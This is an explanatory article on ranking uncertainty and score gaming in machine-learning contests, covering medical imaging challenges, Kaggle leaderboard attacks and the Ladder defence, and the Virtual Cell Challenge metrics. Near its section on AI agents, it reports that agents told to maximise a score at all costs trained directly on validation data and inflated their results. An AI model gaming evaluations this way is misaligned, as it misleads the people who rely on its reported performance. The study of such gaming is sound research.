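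Small test sets explain much of this. The median task in the survey had only 20 test cases. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated test sets of various sizes from the results of 19 programs on 12 segmentation tasks. A typical 95 percent confidence interval for mean Dice, which gives a range of plausible values for a program's true average, was about 0.1 wide with 50 cases and 0.05 wide with 250. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, 20 cases would give an interval about 0.16 wide, for example from 0.77 to 0.93.

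Two medical entries can have overlapping intervals even though one is clearly better. A paired test like the one in TrackML can compare two programs more precisely than these intervals allow.

Small test sets can miss rare failures. If a program fails on 5 percent of patients, a test set of 20 will contain no failures 36 percent of the time. The program might then win easily on those patients and lose badly on the next 20. Such a reversal can happen even when the programs aren't nearly tied, because the contest has too few cases to show how often each one fails.

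### Which choices were more stable

The researchers also used the bootstrap to compare ranking methods. Rankings were significantly more stable when they used the mean instead of the median, and when they averaged scores before ranking. In the preprint, Maier-Hein and colleagues also advise organisers that Dice gives more stable rankings than Hausdorff distance, which gives more stable rankings than HD95. The last result is a little surprising because HD95 is meant to reduce the influence of stray points, but the difference between 11 and 9 percent is about one task.

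These are averages over many tasks and may not hold for every contest. In the five-case example, A would keep first place in 94 percent of resamples if the organisers ranked the algorithms on each case and then averaged the ranks, while B would keep it in 67 percent if they averaged the scores and then ranked the algorithms. Ranking on each case first probably did worse in the real contests because many entries had almost equal scores on each case, and this method counts a lead of 0.001 as much as a lead of 0.1.

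A stable ranking is not necessarily right. An alphabetical list of the teams would be perfectly stable, but it would not reflect how well their algorithms perform. Dice may give more stable rankings than Hausdorff distance and still be the wrong measure for a surgeon who needs to know how far the outline could be from a blood vessel. The preprint also notes that ranking before aggregating is less stable but handles missing results more easily.

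Choosing several measures does not necessarily help. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* warns against combining measures that are mathematically related, such as Dice and intersection over union (IoU), which is the shared area divided by the total area that the two outlines cover. On any one case,

IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice),

so a composite score that includes both gives overlap a double weight. An analysis of 138 contests found three whose organisers had used two versions of the same measure without realising it.

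Averages can also hide important failures, as Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, which draws on the views of 92 experts. In one of their examples, a program that finds instruments in videos of operations has a respectable mean Dice over all frames but does much worse in the two most important and complex phases. They also found that treating frames from the same operation as independent can make results look more certain than they are and change the ranking of programs. Organisers may learn little more about new patients from thousands of frames of ten operations than they would from ten cases.

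### Showing the uncertainty

*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* describes challengeR, a free software package developed by some of the same researchers. It produces a report on ranking uncertainty from a table of results. Of 83 contests with results published in journals, none had included a graph of the uncertainty, and 27 percent gave only a table of ranks.

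For each entry, challengeR plots how often it took each place in the bootstrap resamples, with a 95 percent interval for its rank. It also tests whether each pair of entries differs significantly, adjusting for the number of comparisons, and shows how the order changes under other ranking methods.

The developers demonstrated the package on two simulated contests with five entries and 50 test cases each. In one, every entry was better than the next on every case. In the other, all the scores came from the same random distribution. Both contests produced the same ranking from first to fifth, but the bootstrap plots showed each entry in a single place in the first contest and scattered over many places in the second.

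They also applied it to the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2018 contest with 19 entries and tasks on ten parts of the body. For this analysis, they ranked entries by significance tests, with ties where the tests found no difference. On a task with many test cases, the leading entry came first in all 1,000 resamples. On another with only ten cases and almost perfect scores, the interval for the fifth-ranked entry ran from 4th to 13th place, and all 19 entries tied for first in at least 13 resamples.

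Such ties are better supported than an order based on tiny differences, but they don't prove that two programs are equally good, because a test with too few cases can miss a real difference. The bootstrap is also unreliable with very few cases. André and colleagues found that with ten cases, bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true mean Dice 95 percent of the time did so only 88 to 89 percent of the time.

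Maier-Hein and colleagues also found that a significance test and a bootstrap gave conflicting results in some contests. Suppose program A beats program B by 0.02 in Dice score on 18 of 20 cases and loses by 0.44 on the other two. B has the higher mean Dice, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the order of the differences, favours A with a p-value of about 0.01. Organisers should therefore use a test that matches their ranking rule.

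### Claims of superiority in research papers

Ordinary research papers, which usually compare a new program with earlier ones, have the same weakness. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. More than half gave no measure of how much performance varied, and only one gave confidence intervals. The American regulator, the FDA, requires these intervals from companies that seek approval for medical AI devices.

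In a follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that the claimed winner was not really better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5 percent in 53 percent of the segmentation papers, and above 30 percent in a quarter of them. The median improvement was 0.01 in Dice, and the median test set had 62 images. The researchers calculate that a paper would need about ten times as many images to support an improvement that small. That is about 30 times the size of the median test set in the 2018 survey of contests.

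The papers didn't include results for individual images, so the researchers estimated from other data how much the results varied and how closely two programs' results agreed. They got similar answers when they varied the assumed agreement. The estimates don't account for authors trying several versions of their own program on the same test set, which would make false claims more common.

### Have contests improved?

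Test sets have grown. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) covers 249 contests held from 2018 to 2023 and reports a median of 102 test cases per task, and 72 for segmentation tasks. By the calculation above, 72 cases would still give a typical interval about 0.08 wide for mean Dice, so a lead of 0.01 remains weak evidence unless the two programs perform very similarly on each case.

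Organisers have also moved from collecting teams' results to collecting their programs. Until 2021, more than 70 percent of tasks each year required results, but in 2023, 75 percent required the program. Teams that submit a program can't look through their results and withhold the bad ones. They could still write one that returns nothing when its confidence is low, so organisers still need a rule for missing results.

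Several recent contest reports include the kind of check that was missing in 2018. *KPIs 2024 Challenge* (2025), on segmenting the kidney's filtering units, includes bootstrap plots like challengeR's. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025), on an eye-scan contest, reports that the first two places were secure but the intervals for third to ninth place overlapped substantially. In a second task, predicting how the disease would develop, no two teams differed significantly, and the best score came almost entirely from predicting that patients would remain stable. These examples show that organisers have the tools to run such checks, but not how many organisers use them.

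In the autoPET2 contest of 2023, teams wrote programs to find tumours in whole-body scans. They trained the programs on scans from one hospital, and the organisers tested them on 200 scans from five groups of patients. *AutoPET Challenge on Fully Automated Lesion Segmentation in Oncologic PET/CT Imaging* (Dexl, Gatidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking combined Dice, with double weight, and the volumes of falsely marked and missed tissue. The team with the highest Dice, Blackbean, finished second because its program falsely marked an average of 161 millilitres per scan, compared with 88 for the winner, BAMF Health.

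The organisers resampled the test set 1,000 times and tried three other ranking methods. The leading teams' ranks overlapped, the order changed with the method, and Dexl and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. Fifty of the scans used a different radioactive tracer, which also collects in healthy organs such as the salivary glands. The median team falsely marked 630 millilitres per scan in this group, compared with 22 in the next worst group, so these 50 scans dominated the average and therefore the ranking for falsely marked volume.

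A bootstrap covers the uncertainty from the choice of test cases but not from the choice of performance measure, which also affected the ranking in a contest on spotting early cancer in the oesophagus. The organisers ranked programs by the share of flagged images that really showed cancer, at a setting that caught 90 percent of the cancers. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), they report that the winning team, ISMY, came first in 60 percent of resamples and the runner-up, UT, in 30 percent. When they used a related measure that summarises performance over all settings, UT came first in 58 percent, a third team in 40 percent, and ISMY in less than 1 percent.

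## Kaggle: do repeated submissions overfit the leaderboard?

The bootstrap checks on medical contests measured luck in the choice of patients, but they don't detect entrants who tune their programs to the test cases. Kaggle entrants can do that, because each submission earns a score on the public part of the test data, and the most popular contests collect tens of thousands of submissions. Most public scores have held up well on the private data, though that much feedback could in theory make the public leaderboard almost meaningless. The order of the leaders can still be a matter of luck.

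### How a score gives away the answers

A contest might have 12,000 yes-or-no test questions, of which 4,000 count towards the public leaderboard, without entrants knowing which. A team can still find out whether a question counts by changing only that answer and resubmitting. If the score rises by 1/4,000, the new answer is right. If it falls by 1/4,000, the old answer was right, and if it stays the same, the question isn't in the public part.

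This method is slow. In 400 submissions, a team that started with random guesses would learn only about 133 public answers, because two thirds of its changes would fall on private questions. It would already have guessed about half of the 133 correctly, so its public accuracy would rise by only 1.7 percentage points.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt describe a much faster attack, in which the attacker never looks at the questions:

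1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 percent.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets about 2,000 of the 4,000 public answers right, and luck typically moves this number by about 32 either way. The lists that the attacker keeps average about 2,025. On any one public question, a kept list is therefore right about 50.6 percent of the time. That edge is useless in a single list, but it adds up in a vote among hundreds of lists, while their random errors partly cancel out. The expected results are:

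| Random lists submitted | Best single list, public | Majority vote, public | Majority vote, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

The private accuracy stays at 50 percent because the attacker has learned nothing about the other 8,000 questions. The public gain doubles each time the number of submissions quadruples. With k submissions and n public questions, and k well below n, the public accuracy is roughly

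0.5 + 0.22 × √(k/n).

The square root of k appears because the votes' combined lean towards the right answers grows in proportion to the number of lists, while their random variation grows only with the square root of that number. More public questions weaken the attack because chance then shifts a random list's score by a smaller fraction of the total.

An attacker could do better by reversing every answer in the discarded lists, which turns a score below 50 percent into one above it. With 400 submissions, that would raise the public accuracy from 57 to about 60 percent. Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack. Kaggle rounded them to five decimal places at the time, but Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even if the published scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points in this example.

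The attack can't win a prize, because the private leaderboard decides the prizes. The more realistic danger is that honest teams also unintentionally favor submissions that scored well by luck, and then pick the wrong ones for the final evaluation.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. The organisers choose a margin η, and for each submission the server follows three steps:

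1. Calculate the score on the public data.
2. If it beats the team's best published score by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best score again.

Between improvements, a team learns only that its latest submission wasn't good enough. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most about 1/η times, so few different sequences of feedback are possible. That limits how closely a team can fit its submissions to the public data, however many it makes.

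The guarantee concerns the gap between the best published score and the true score of the best submission so far. With high probability, and with a suitable margin, this gap never exceeds a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The Ladder's advantage is that its error bound grows slowly with k, the number of submissions. If a team with 4,000 public examples makes 10,000 submissions instead of 100, the possible error under ordinary scoring becomes ten times as large, but the Ladder's bound rises by only about 11 percent. The bound is still too loose to show how accurate a particular leaderboard is. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples, the full formula allows an error of more than 20 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

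For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed margin with a statistical test. The server compares the new submission with the previous best on each example, and publishes the score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt tried the random-label attack on this version, with 4,000 of the 12,000 labels public, and adapted the attack to keep only lists that had improved on the best score. The public score rose no higher than the expected best score from the same number of random lists.

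To test whether the Ladder would disturb an ordinary contest, they also used it to rescore 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test examples. In the private top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped. In the public top ten, fifth place dropped to seventh, and the two entries below it moved up. Entrants had hardly overfitted in this contest, so the experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm when overfitting is not a problem. The evidence that it can protect a leaderboard from overfitting comes from the artificial attack.

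### Public and private scores in 120 contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, to find out how common overfitting is. Entrants got no feedback from the private data, so the difference between a submission's public and private scores is a natural measure of overfitting.

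The researchers looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. They first plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If entrants had overfitted heavily, later submissions would have kept gaining public accuracy while their private accuracy levelled off. In 33 of the 34 contests, the line through the points stayed close to the line where public and private accuracy are equal.

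Then they repeated the comparison for the 10 percent of submissions with the highest public accuracy, which had the most opportunity to overfit. The differences were still small, usually below one percentage point. In Allstate's contest to predict car insurance purchases, the top public accuracies were about a point too high. With nearly 200,000 test examples, chance would typically cause a difference of only about a quarter of a point, so chance probably wasn't the only cause.

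The top submissions to a speech-recognition contest did slightly better on the private data than on the public data, even though this contest seems the most likely to show overfitting. It had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples.

Finally, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test data would produce a gap as large as the one observed. In the four contests with the most submissions, improbable gaps were most common among the top 10 percent of submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among each team's first submission. Overfitting would produce this order, but the test is sensitive enough that it can also detect gaps too small to matter. Many submissions also resemble each other, so they aren't independent evidence.

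Only five of the 34 contests had an average gap of more than two points, and all five had unusual test data:

| Contest | What was unusual |
|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | the public and private parts differed systematically |
| Contest 3641, on brain recordings | about 4,000 test examples from only seven people |
| Contest 12681 | 90 public test examples |
| Contest 12349 | 209 private test examples |
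| Contest 5903 | 100 private test examples |

Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of these as real cases of overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. That is reasonable for the robot contest but less certain for the small ones, since repeated submissions should do the most damage when the test set is small. If the gaps were due to luck alone, some private scores should have been higher than the public ones, but the public scores were higher in all five contests. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

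The other 86 contests used different measures but had similar results. Kaggle had released only total scores for these contests, so the researchers couldn't calculate how much of each gap was due to chance. In the contests' data descriptions and forums, they found possible reasons for the few large gaps, such as a second stage with new test data.

A gap of one point can matter little for judging how well a method works and still change the winner. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes such a case in a Kaggle contest. The submission with the author's best private score, 0.860, had scored only 0.844 in public. A reference model had the best public score the author recorded, 0.856, but scored just 0.832 in private. The author had not selected the strongest submission and missed a medal-class result.

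### Why there was so little overfitting

One explanation is that a team ignores most of the information in the exact scores if it uses the public score only to check whether a new submission clearly beats its old one. Blum and Hardt point out that such a team is in effect running the Ladder on itself. The random-label attack, by contrast, works because the attacker combines all the scores, including those of label lists that have no other use.

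In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) describe several other reasons why repeated submissions may not overfit the leaderboard. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that submissions to the same contest tend to make similar predictions. If 100 entries are nearly copies of each other, there are far fewer than 100 chances for one to score well by luck. Feldman and colleagues showed that a large number of classes makes an attack harder, because ruling out one answer leaves many others possible. Zrnic and Hardt studied analysts who make limited use of the feedback because they rely mainly on recent results or stay close to their starting point.

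Bertran and colleagues favour the idea that successful methods are simple to describe. A winning method might consist of a standard type of network, a training algorithm and a few settings. A description that short can't encode thousands of test labels, so memorising them can't explain much of the method's success.

All of this concerns new data from the same source. Kaggle usually shuffles the examples before dividing them between the public and private leaderboards, so a program that relies on a flaw in the data does equally well on both. *LeakBench* (2026) gives examples from medicine, where variables in a patient's record can contain information that would not be available when a doctor needs the prediction. Automatic methods that maximised the score on data held back from training (the validation score) chose these variables without being instructed to exploit leaks. In one comparison,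 a model scored 0.28 with the leaking variables and 0.14 without them. A private leaderboard with the same variables would not have exposed the difference.

Conditions can also change after the data are collected. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's history, describes a contest in which trends shifted and models tuned to the public leaderboard did worse than models tested on several divisions of the training data, without hand-picked constants. Bertran and colleagues summarise a study in which Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two widely used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell noticeably, but most improvements on the old images were also improvements on the new ones. The order of methods can therefore stay the same even when a change makes their scores too optimistic, at least when the new data are collected in nearly the same way.

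### The winner's curse

Even without feedback, a winner's score tends to be too high, because the luckiest of many similar entries usually comes first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Pavão called it "organizer overfitting". In the random-label example, the best of 1,600 lists scores 52.7 percent on the public leaderboard before the attacker has used the scores, although every list has a true accuracy of 50 percent. The further rise to 63.9 percent, when the attacker uses those scores to combine the lists, is overfitting.

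A private leaderboard prevents overfitting but not the winner's curse, because it also ranks many entries on one limited set of examples. Blum and Hardt prove that no method of scoring can avoid errors on the order of

√(log k / n),

even if the entrants fix all k submissions in advance. This grows very slowly with the number of submissions, which is why the best random list gains so little between 100 and 1,600. The same bias arises when the developer of a language model tests many versions and publishes only the best result. Organisers can remove it by testing the leading entries again on fresh data and using only the new scores.

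### How large a lead has to be

Whether a lead exceeds chance depends on the number of test examples and on how often the two entries differ. Examples that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between them. Let d be the share of examples that exactly one of them gets right. If the two are equally good, their gap will stay below

1.96 × √(d/n)

in about 95 percent of test sets of size n. Two programs with 90 percent accuracy and unrelated errors have d = 0.18. Entries to the same contest often make similar errors, and d might then be 0.04:

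| Test examples | Lead needed, unrelated errors | Lead needed, similar errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.83 points | 0.39 points |
| 100,000 | 0.26 points | 0.12 points |

So a lead of 0.1 points between two similar entries would need about 154,000 test examples. Kaggle leaderboards often show much smaller leads.

These thresholds apply to two entries chosen before anyone sees the results. An organiser who compares the winner with nine rivals has nine chances of a false alarm. The usual correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.77, so with 10,000 examples and similar errors, the winner needs a lead of 0.55 points.

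Blum and Hardt used the private data from the Photo Quality contest to test whether the first entry on the public leaderboard differed from each of the other nine in the top ten. After correction for multiple comparisons, it differed significantly only from the eighth- and ninth-place entries. Although entrants had barely overfitted, the results still didn't establish which of the leading entries was best.

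Roelofs and colleagues chose not to measure overfitting by changes in rank because, when hundreds of teams have almost the same score, tiny random differences between the public and private data can move a team many places. A large shake-up can therefore happen in a contest where nobody has overfitted.

### AI agents that search for days

The contests in the 2019 analysis had human entrants, whose time and energy are limited. An AI agent, here meaning a language model that writes and runs its own code, can try variants around the clock. The main test for such agents is MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past Kaggle contests.

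Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied agents that try many solutions to a contest and submit the one with the best validation score. The agents would have won medals in another 9 to 13 percent of runs if they had chosen by test score instead. Other researchers found that performance levelled off within a day of searching. Part of the medal gap is due to the winner's curse. Picking the best of many solutions by test score also benefits from luck on the test set, so some gap would remain even if the agents had not overfitted at all.

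Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, looked for the cause. In earlier systems, agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores. A solution could look good because of an easy division or a bug, and the agent would then build on it. The new system kept the same division for the whole search. Agents trained on 80 percent of the data, a separate program scored their solutions on 10 percent, and the system used the last 10 percent only to choose the final entry. Agents saw the scores but not the answers used to compute them.

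The results below are average percentile ranks among the human entrants in 30 contests, where 100 means first place:

| Scoring | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed scoring, the agents kept improving. The results were almost the same whether the system chose the final entry by the scores that had guided the search or by the unused 10 percent of the data. If the agents had overfitted heavily to the scores they saw, the unused data would have led to clearly better choices. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that unreliable scoring had caused most of the earlier trouble, but they warn that real overfitting may appear when agents get more computing power.

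Bertran and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Opus on eight data sets, including images, text and census records. The agents made as many as several hundred attempts on each data set and received only a score for each attempt. Their validation results stayed close to their results on data that nobody had used for feedback. The researchers then replaced the score with a single bit showing only whether the latest model beat the previous best. With this even stricter version of the Ladder, the agents did at least as well on all eight data sets.

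They also tested their idea that good methods have short descriptions. Another agent summarised each successful method in at most 32 tokens (pieces of words), and a fresh agent had to rebuild it from the summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model performed better than the original or within 5 percent of it.

But when the researchers gave the agents the validation examples with their answers and told them to maximise the score at all costs, many trained directly on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on unused data. Fresh agents given a short description could not reproduce any of these 38 gains, so this test might help organisers detect overfitting without new test data.

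The reassuring result therefore still holds for agents that receive only scores from a fixed, hidden test. But those agents also had neutral instructions, to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. Nobody in these experiments told an agent to win at any cost while showing it only scores, which is when an agent might try something like the random-label attack. The amount of reuse also matters. Bertran's agents made a few hundred attempts against at least 5,000 examples, far less reuse than the ARC Prize's 100 private tasks had undergone. A public ranking can also fail without overfitting by agents, as in the AssetOpsBench contest, where the public and hidden scores disagreed.

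### Old contests and live ones

Another weakness of testing agents on past Kaggle contests is that an agent's language model may have seen the discussions and winning solutions in training, since these are often on the internet. Hiding the test labels doesn't fix this, because the agent may already know which methods won. *AgentGA* (2026) acknowledges this risk for its own results.

MLE-bench also has to build its own test sets, by setting aside part of each contest's original training data. It then compares an agent's score with the scores that human entrants earned on the real private data. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) checked the results by submitting agents' solutions to the real Kaggle contests. Two of the best systems won medals in 27 percent of contests on MLE-bench but in only 13 percent on Kaggle, and often not in the same contests. The percentages are consistent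 with a set of 15 contests, which would make the difference four medals versus two. All six systems in the comparison did worse on Kaggle, but they were tested on the same contests, so a rebuilt test set that happened to be easy would have raised all their MLE-bench scores. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that the agents overfitted, though it is a reason to distrust comparisons with human medallists.

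Kulibaba and colleagues also tested agents on 11 contests from 2024 and 2025, and none won a medal. Their own agent beat 14 percent of human entrants in these contests, compared with about 48 percent in the older ones. The newer contests may have been harder, or the models' training data may have included more about the older ones. The agents used models that are now well behind the best, so the low figures are weak evidence of what agents can do today.

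Newer tests avoid some of these problems. *TML-Bench* uses only contests that began after its models' training data ended, switches off internet access and takes the median of five runs, so that one lucky run doesn't set the score. *CoMind* (2025) tested its agent in eight Kaggle contests that were still running, so there were no winning solutions to copy. But the live ranks came from the public leaderboard, so they can't show whether the agent's score would hold up on the private one.

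Live contests also make limits on submissions harder to enforce, because one person can run hundreds of agents under separate accounts. The Ladder normally records each team's best score separately, so a person could use multiple accounts to get around it too. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard. A new submission from any account then has to clearly beat the entry that holds a place to take it.

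## The Virtual Cell Challenge: metrics that entrants learned to exploit

A hidden test set prevents leaderboard overfitting, but it can't fix a metric on which bad predictions score well, because they will score just as well on new data. The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge had this problem. The Arc Institute, a biomedical research institute in California, ranked entries on three metrics, and entrants learned to raise their scores on two by accepting a worse score on the third. Arc responded with a second prize that year and a new scoring system in 2026.

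### What entrants had to predict

Biologists measure a gene's activity, called its expression, by counting the RNA copies that a cell makes of it. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they silence one gene in each cell and then measure the expression of all the others. Each silenced gene is a "perturbation", and its effect is how the expression of each other gene rises or falls.

Arc silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Entrants received the results for 150 perturbations. Another 50 determined the public leaderboard, and the last 100 determined the private one. For each test perturbation, a team submitted a set of simulated cells with values for about 18,000 genes. It also submitted its own simulated control cells, with no gene silenced.

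According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, about 90 percent of drugs fail in clinical trials because they don't work well enough or have unintended effects. With a reliable model, researchers could try thousands of interventions on a computer and test only the most promising ones in the laboratory.

### The three metrics

The simplest metric was the mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference between predicted and true expression over all genes. Silencing one gene usually changes the others little, so a program can get a low MAE by predicting almost the same profile for every silenced gene. Palla's *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* describes how researchers introduced a discrimination score to expose such programs.

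Arc's version, the perturbation discrimination score (PDS), starts from the predicted change in each gene, averaged over the simulated cells. The evaluation software calculates the distance between this prediction p and the true effect t of every test perturbation:

d(p, t) = Σ |pⱼ − tⱼ|, summed over all genes j.

If the right perturbation is the r-th closest of N, then

PDS = 1 − (r − 1)/N.

A program that makes the same prediction for all 50 public perturbations averages 0.51, because the right answers then take each rank from 1st to 50th exactly once.

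The differential expression score (DES) measures how well a program identifies the genes affected by a perturbation. The scoring software uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to list the genes whose expression differs between perturbed and control cells, once for the real cells and once for the simulated ones. DES is the share of genes on the real list that also appear on the simulated list. If the simulated list is longer, the software first shortens it to the length of the real one by keeping the genes with the largest predicted changes.

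### A floor at zero

Arc compared each metric with a baseline that always predicts the average effect of the training perturbations. An entry got 0 on a metric if it was no better than this baseline and 1 if it was perfect, with a straight line in between:

scaled score = max(0, (value − baseline) / (perfect − baseline)).

The total was the mean of the three scaled scores, multiplied by 100. lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, an entrant's blog post, gives the baseline values, from which the value of an improvement follows:

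| Metric | Baseline | Perfect | Improvement | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDS | 0.514 | 1 | 0.01 higher | 0.69 |
| DES | 0.106 | 1 | 0.01 higher | 0.37 |
| MAE | 0.027 | 0 | 0.001 lower | 1.23, but only below 0.027 |

A gain in PDS therefore raised the overall score almost twice as much as the same gain in DES, although the three metrics nominally had equal weights. Arc had also set an easy baseline for PDS and one for MAE that hardly anyone could beat.

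One early entry had a DES of 0.18, a PDS of 0.56 and an MAE of 0.036. Its scaled scores were 0.083 for DES, 0.095 for PDS and −0.33 for MAE. The floor raised the MAE score to 0, so the total was 5.9. It would have been −5.2 without the floor.

The floor made MAE irrelevant to any team that could not beat the baseline on that metric, because an error a hundred times the baseline's got the same score as one slightly above it. In a statement that lcmchris quotes, the organisers defend the floor by arguing that a model may do badly on one metric and still be better on others. They also hoped that someone would improve on the baseline's MAE, but almost all models did worse, and the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics.

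### Why larger predictions scored better

PDS depends only on which true effect is closest to a prediction, so a prediction can be far from all of them and still get full marks. Suppose that silencing gene A raises two other genes by 2 units each, while silencing gene B raises the first by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. For A, a program predicts rises of 2 and 0.2. Both directions are right, but the second rise is far too small. The table shows what happens if the team multiplies the prediction by a constant:

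| Multiplied by | Predicted changes | Distance to A | Distance to B | Closer | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | B | 0.9 |
| 5 | 10 and 1 | 9 | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 and 2 | 18 | 20 | A | 9 |
| 100 | 200 and 20 | 216 | 218 | A | 108 |

The original prediction is closer to the wrong perturbation, B. Multiplying it by ten makes it closer to the right one, A, although its MAE is then ten times as high. On the first gene, A and B have the same true value, so overshooting it adds equally to both distances. On the second gene, A is closer once the prediction exceeds 1. It is 2 units closer when the prediction reaches 2, and any further increase adds equally to both distances.

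With many genes, if a and b are the true effects of A and B, and the prediction p is very large on every gene,

d(p, a) − d(p, b) = Σ sign(pⱼ) × (bⱼ − aⱼ).

The sizes of the predicted changes have dropped out, leaving only their directions. Genes on which the two perturbations differ most count most.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, worked this out while competing as Team Outlier, and also tested it on real measurements. They took the effects of silencing 115 genes in a leukaemia cell line, K562, and used them unchanged as predictions for the contest's stem cells. The PDS was only slightly above 0.5, about what random guesses would get. The same predictions scored almost 0.8 when the team replaced the distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two effects and ignores their size.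 Multiplying the predictions by larger and larger constants raised the ordinary PDS steeply until it levelled off.

PDS stayed near 0.5 even when every prediction was given the same total size as the true effect. Weak perturbations lie close to zero, so a roughly correct prediction can be closer to one of them than to the strong perturbation it was meant to match. Oversized predictions largely avoid this problem but can create the opposite one, because they tend to be closer to strong perturbations whose changes run in the predicted directions. If B changes the same genes as A but twice as much, a very large prediction for A will always be closer to B. Team Outlier therefore used cross-validation on the training data to choose how much to enlarge its predictions.

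Liu and colleagues reject the word "hacking" because the effect follows from the geometry of distances. They add that the size of an effect is hard to predict and depends on laboratory conditions and data processing. They have a point about PDS itself, since enlarging a prediction adds no information and a user could divide the factor out. But the contest asked for simulated cells, and the enlarged predictions were useless without that correction. MAE was supposed to penalize them, but the floor prevented this.

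They suggest either using cosine similarity or fixing the size of every prediction before calculating the distances. Fixing the size is stricter because it requires close agreement with the true directions.

A separate problem came from a mistake in Arc's code, where a misplaced absolute-value function made PDS ignore whether a gene's expression rose or fell. Arc corrected the mistake in early October, a few weeks before the deadline.

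Even the corrected PDS may be a weak way to tell perturbations apart. *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (Marrakchi, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) tested it on real cells instead of predictions. The researchers split the contest's cells into a reference set and a test set, then tried to identify which perturbation had produced each group of test cells. A score based on a trained classifier was more reliable than PDS, even with all the cells. The classifier had seen the same perturbations in training, so the comparison does not show how a better metric would have ranked the entries. But it suggests some of the differences in PDS came from the metric's own errors.

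### Finding affected genes without knowing the perturbation

DES had a low ceiling. LaPierre, an entrant, estimated it in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* by splitting the real cells for each perturbation into two halves and scoring one half against the other, which gave only about 0.39. Some of the supposedly affected genes had almost no expression in either group, and LaPierre suspects that a stray RNA copy or two was enough to make them look significant. The ceiling for the full data may be somewhat higher, because halving the number of cells makes the statistical test less sensitive.

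At 0.39, DES would have contributed about 11 of a possible 33 points to the total, so good predictions could add much less to the score through DES than through PDS. But entrants could raise DES without predicting anything about the silenced gene. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, Chu describes how a team of classmates noticed that the same genes kept appearing on the lists, some for about 100 of the 150 training perturbations. Most of these genes were highly expressed in ordinary cells.

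Arc had also published the number of cells and the typical amount of RNA per cell for each test perturbation. Both figures tend to change when a perturbation harms the cells, so they roughly indicate how many genes it affects. Chu's team used them to estimate the length of each list and filled it with the most highly expressed genes. This raised DES to 0.239, more than double the baseline, without using the identity of the silenced gene.

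Other teams reached a similar result by submitting their control cells as raw counts and their perturbed cells converted with log1p, which replaces a count x with ln(1 + x). A gene with 100 copies then appears to fall to 4.6, a factor of 22, while a gene with one copy falls only to 0.69. Almost every gene looks affected, so the software shortens the list to the genes with the largest changes, which are the most highly expressed ones.

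After Arc updated its software to reject submissions with mismatched scales, Chu found a way around the check. If a team sets all its control cells close to zero and submits the average real control cell for every perturbation, the most highly expressed genes again show the largest changes. MAE and PDS stay at about the baseline because the perturbed profiles are realistic. On the training data, the method gave a DES of 0.32 and a total score of 10.2. Chu found it after final submissions had begun, so the team couldn't check the score on the public leaderboard.

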